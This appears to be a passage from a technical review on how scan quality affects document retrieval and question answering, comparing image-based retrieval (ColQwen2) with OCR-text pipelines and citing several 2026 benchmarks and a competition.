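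| Page quality | ColQwen2 | Nougat text | Llama text | ColQwen2, no slides | Llama text, no slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, digital original | 29.7 | 23.3 | 51.5 | 19.1 | 37.7 |
| 1, good scan | 24.4 | 32.2 | 48.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 |
| 2, imperfect scan | 20.1 | 31.2 | 45.8 | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 3, severely degraded | 21.0 | 23.0 | 45.2 | 21.0 | 45.2 |

Text from Llama gave the best results at every quality level. When slides are excluded, though, ColQwen2 and the Llama pipeline both do worse on digital originals than on severely degraded pages. The four levels contain different documents, so the table can't separate the effect of bad scanning from that of harder material. The questions may also favour the Llama pipeline. Llama 3.3 wrote them and processes only text, so it must have worked from extracted text, which would give that pipeline an advantage if it came from the Llama OCR. ColQwen2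 had been fine-tuned for the clean DocVQA pages of ViDoRe, where it reached a Recall@5 of 66.7%, against 40.6% for OCR text.

The disagreement with RobustVisRAG is smaller than it looks, because its text baselines used a lightweight OCR program and one of them still beat VisRAG on photographed DocVQA pages. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) found that changing only the OCR engine gave a fixed retriever double-digit gains, although text retrieval still trailed image retrieval on questions about visual content. A comparison of the two approaches is therefore of little use unless it includes a strong OCR engine.

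Most and colleagues also scored the answers, and answer quality hardly changed with page quality. The answers are a poor test of reading from images, though, because the language model received OCR text even for the pages that ColQwen2 found. Fewer than 1% of the answers matched the reference exactly.

The 2026 DocSem competition was an accidental test of damaged pages. Systems had to answer a question about a PDF with a number and name the passage that supports it. The system in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (Bondarenko and Nikitin, 2026) scored 85.3% on the organisers' validation files, which were clean digital documents. The final test used low-resolution scans with a diagonal watermark, and there the system scored 13.58% and placed 149th of 163 teams. It turns pages into text before the search, so a transcription error can spoil both the search and the answer.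 It scored only 0.29% on the scans with Tesseract, an older OCR program, and reached 13.58% when a multimodal model did the transcription instead. The winning team scored 85% on the same scans, so the pages were readable. Bondarenko and Nikitin had verified the files' checksums before the deadline but hadn't looked at the pages.

The type of damage also affects how well models read pages. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) tests how well models convert physically recaptured pages into text. On flat, evenly lit scans, specialised models were almost as accurate as on digital originals. Pages photographed at a steep angle, which makes lines of text seem to converge, were among the hardest. RobustVisRAG's five photographic conditions do not include steep angles.
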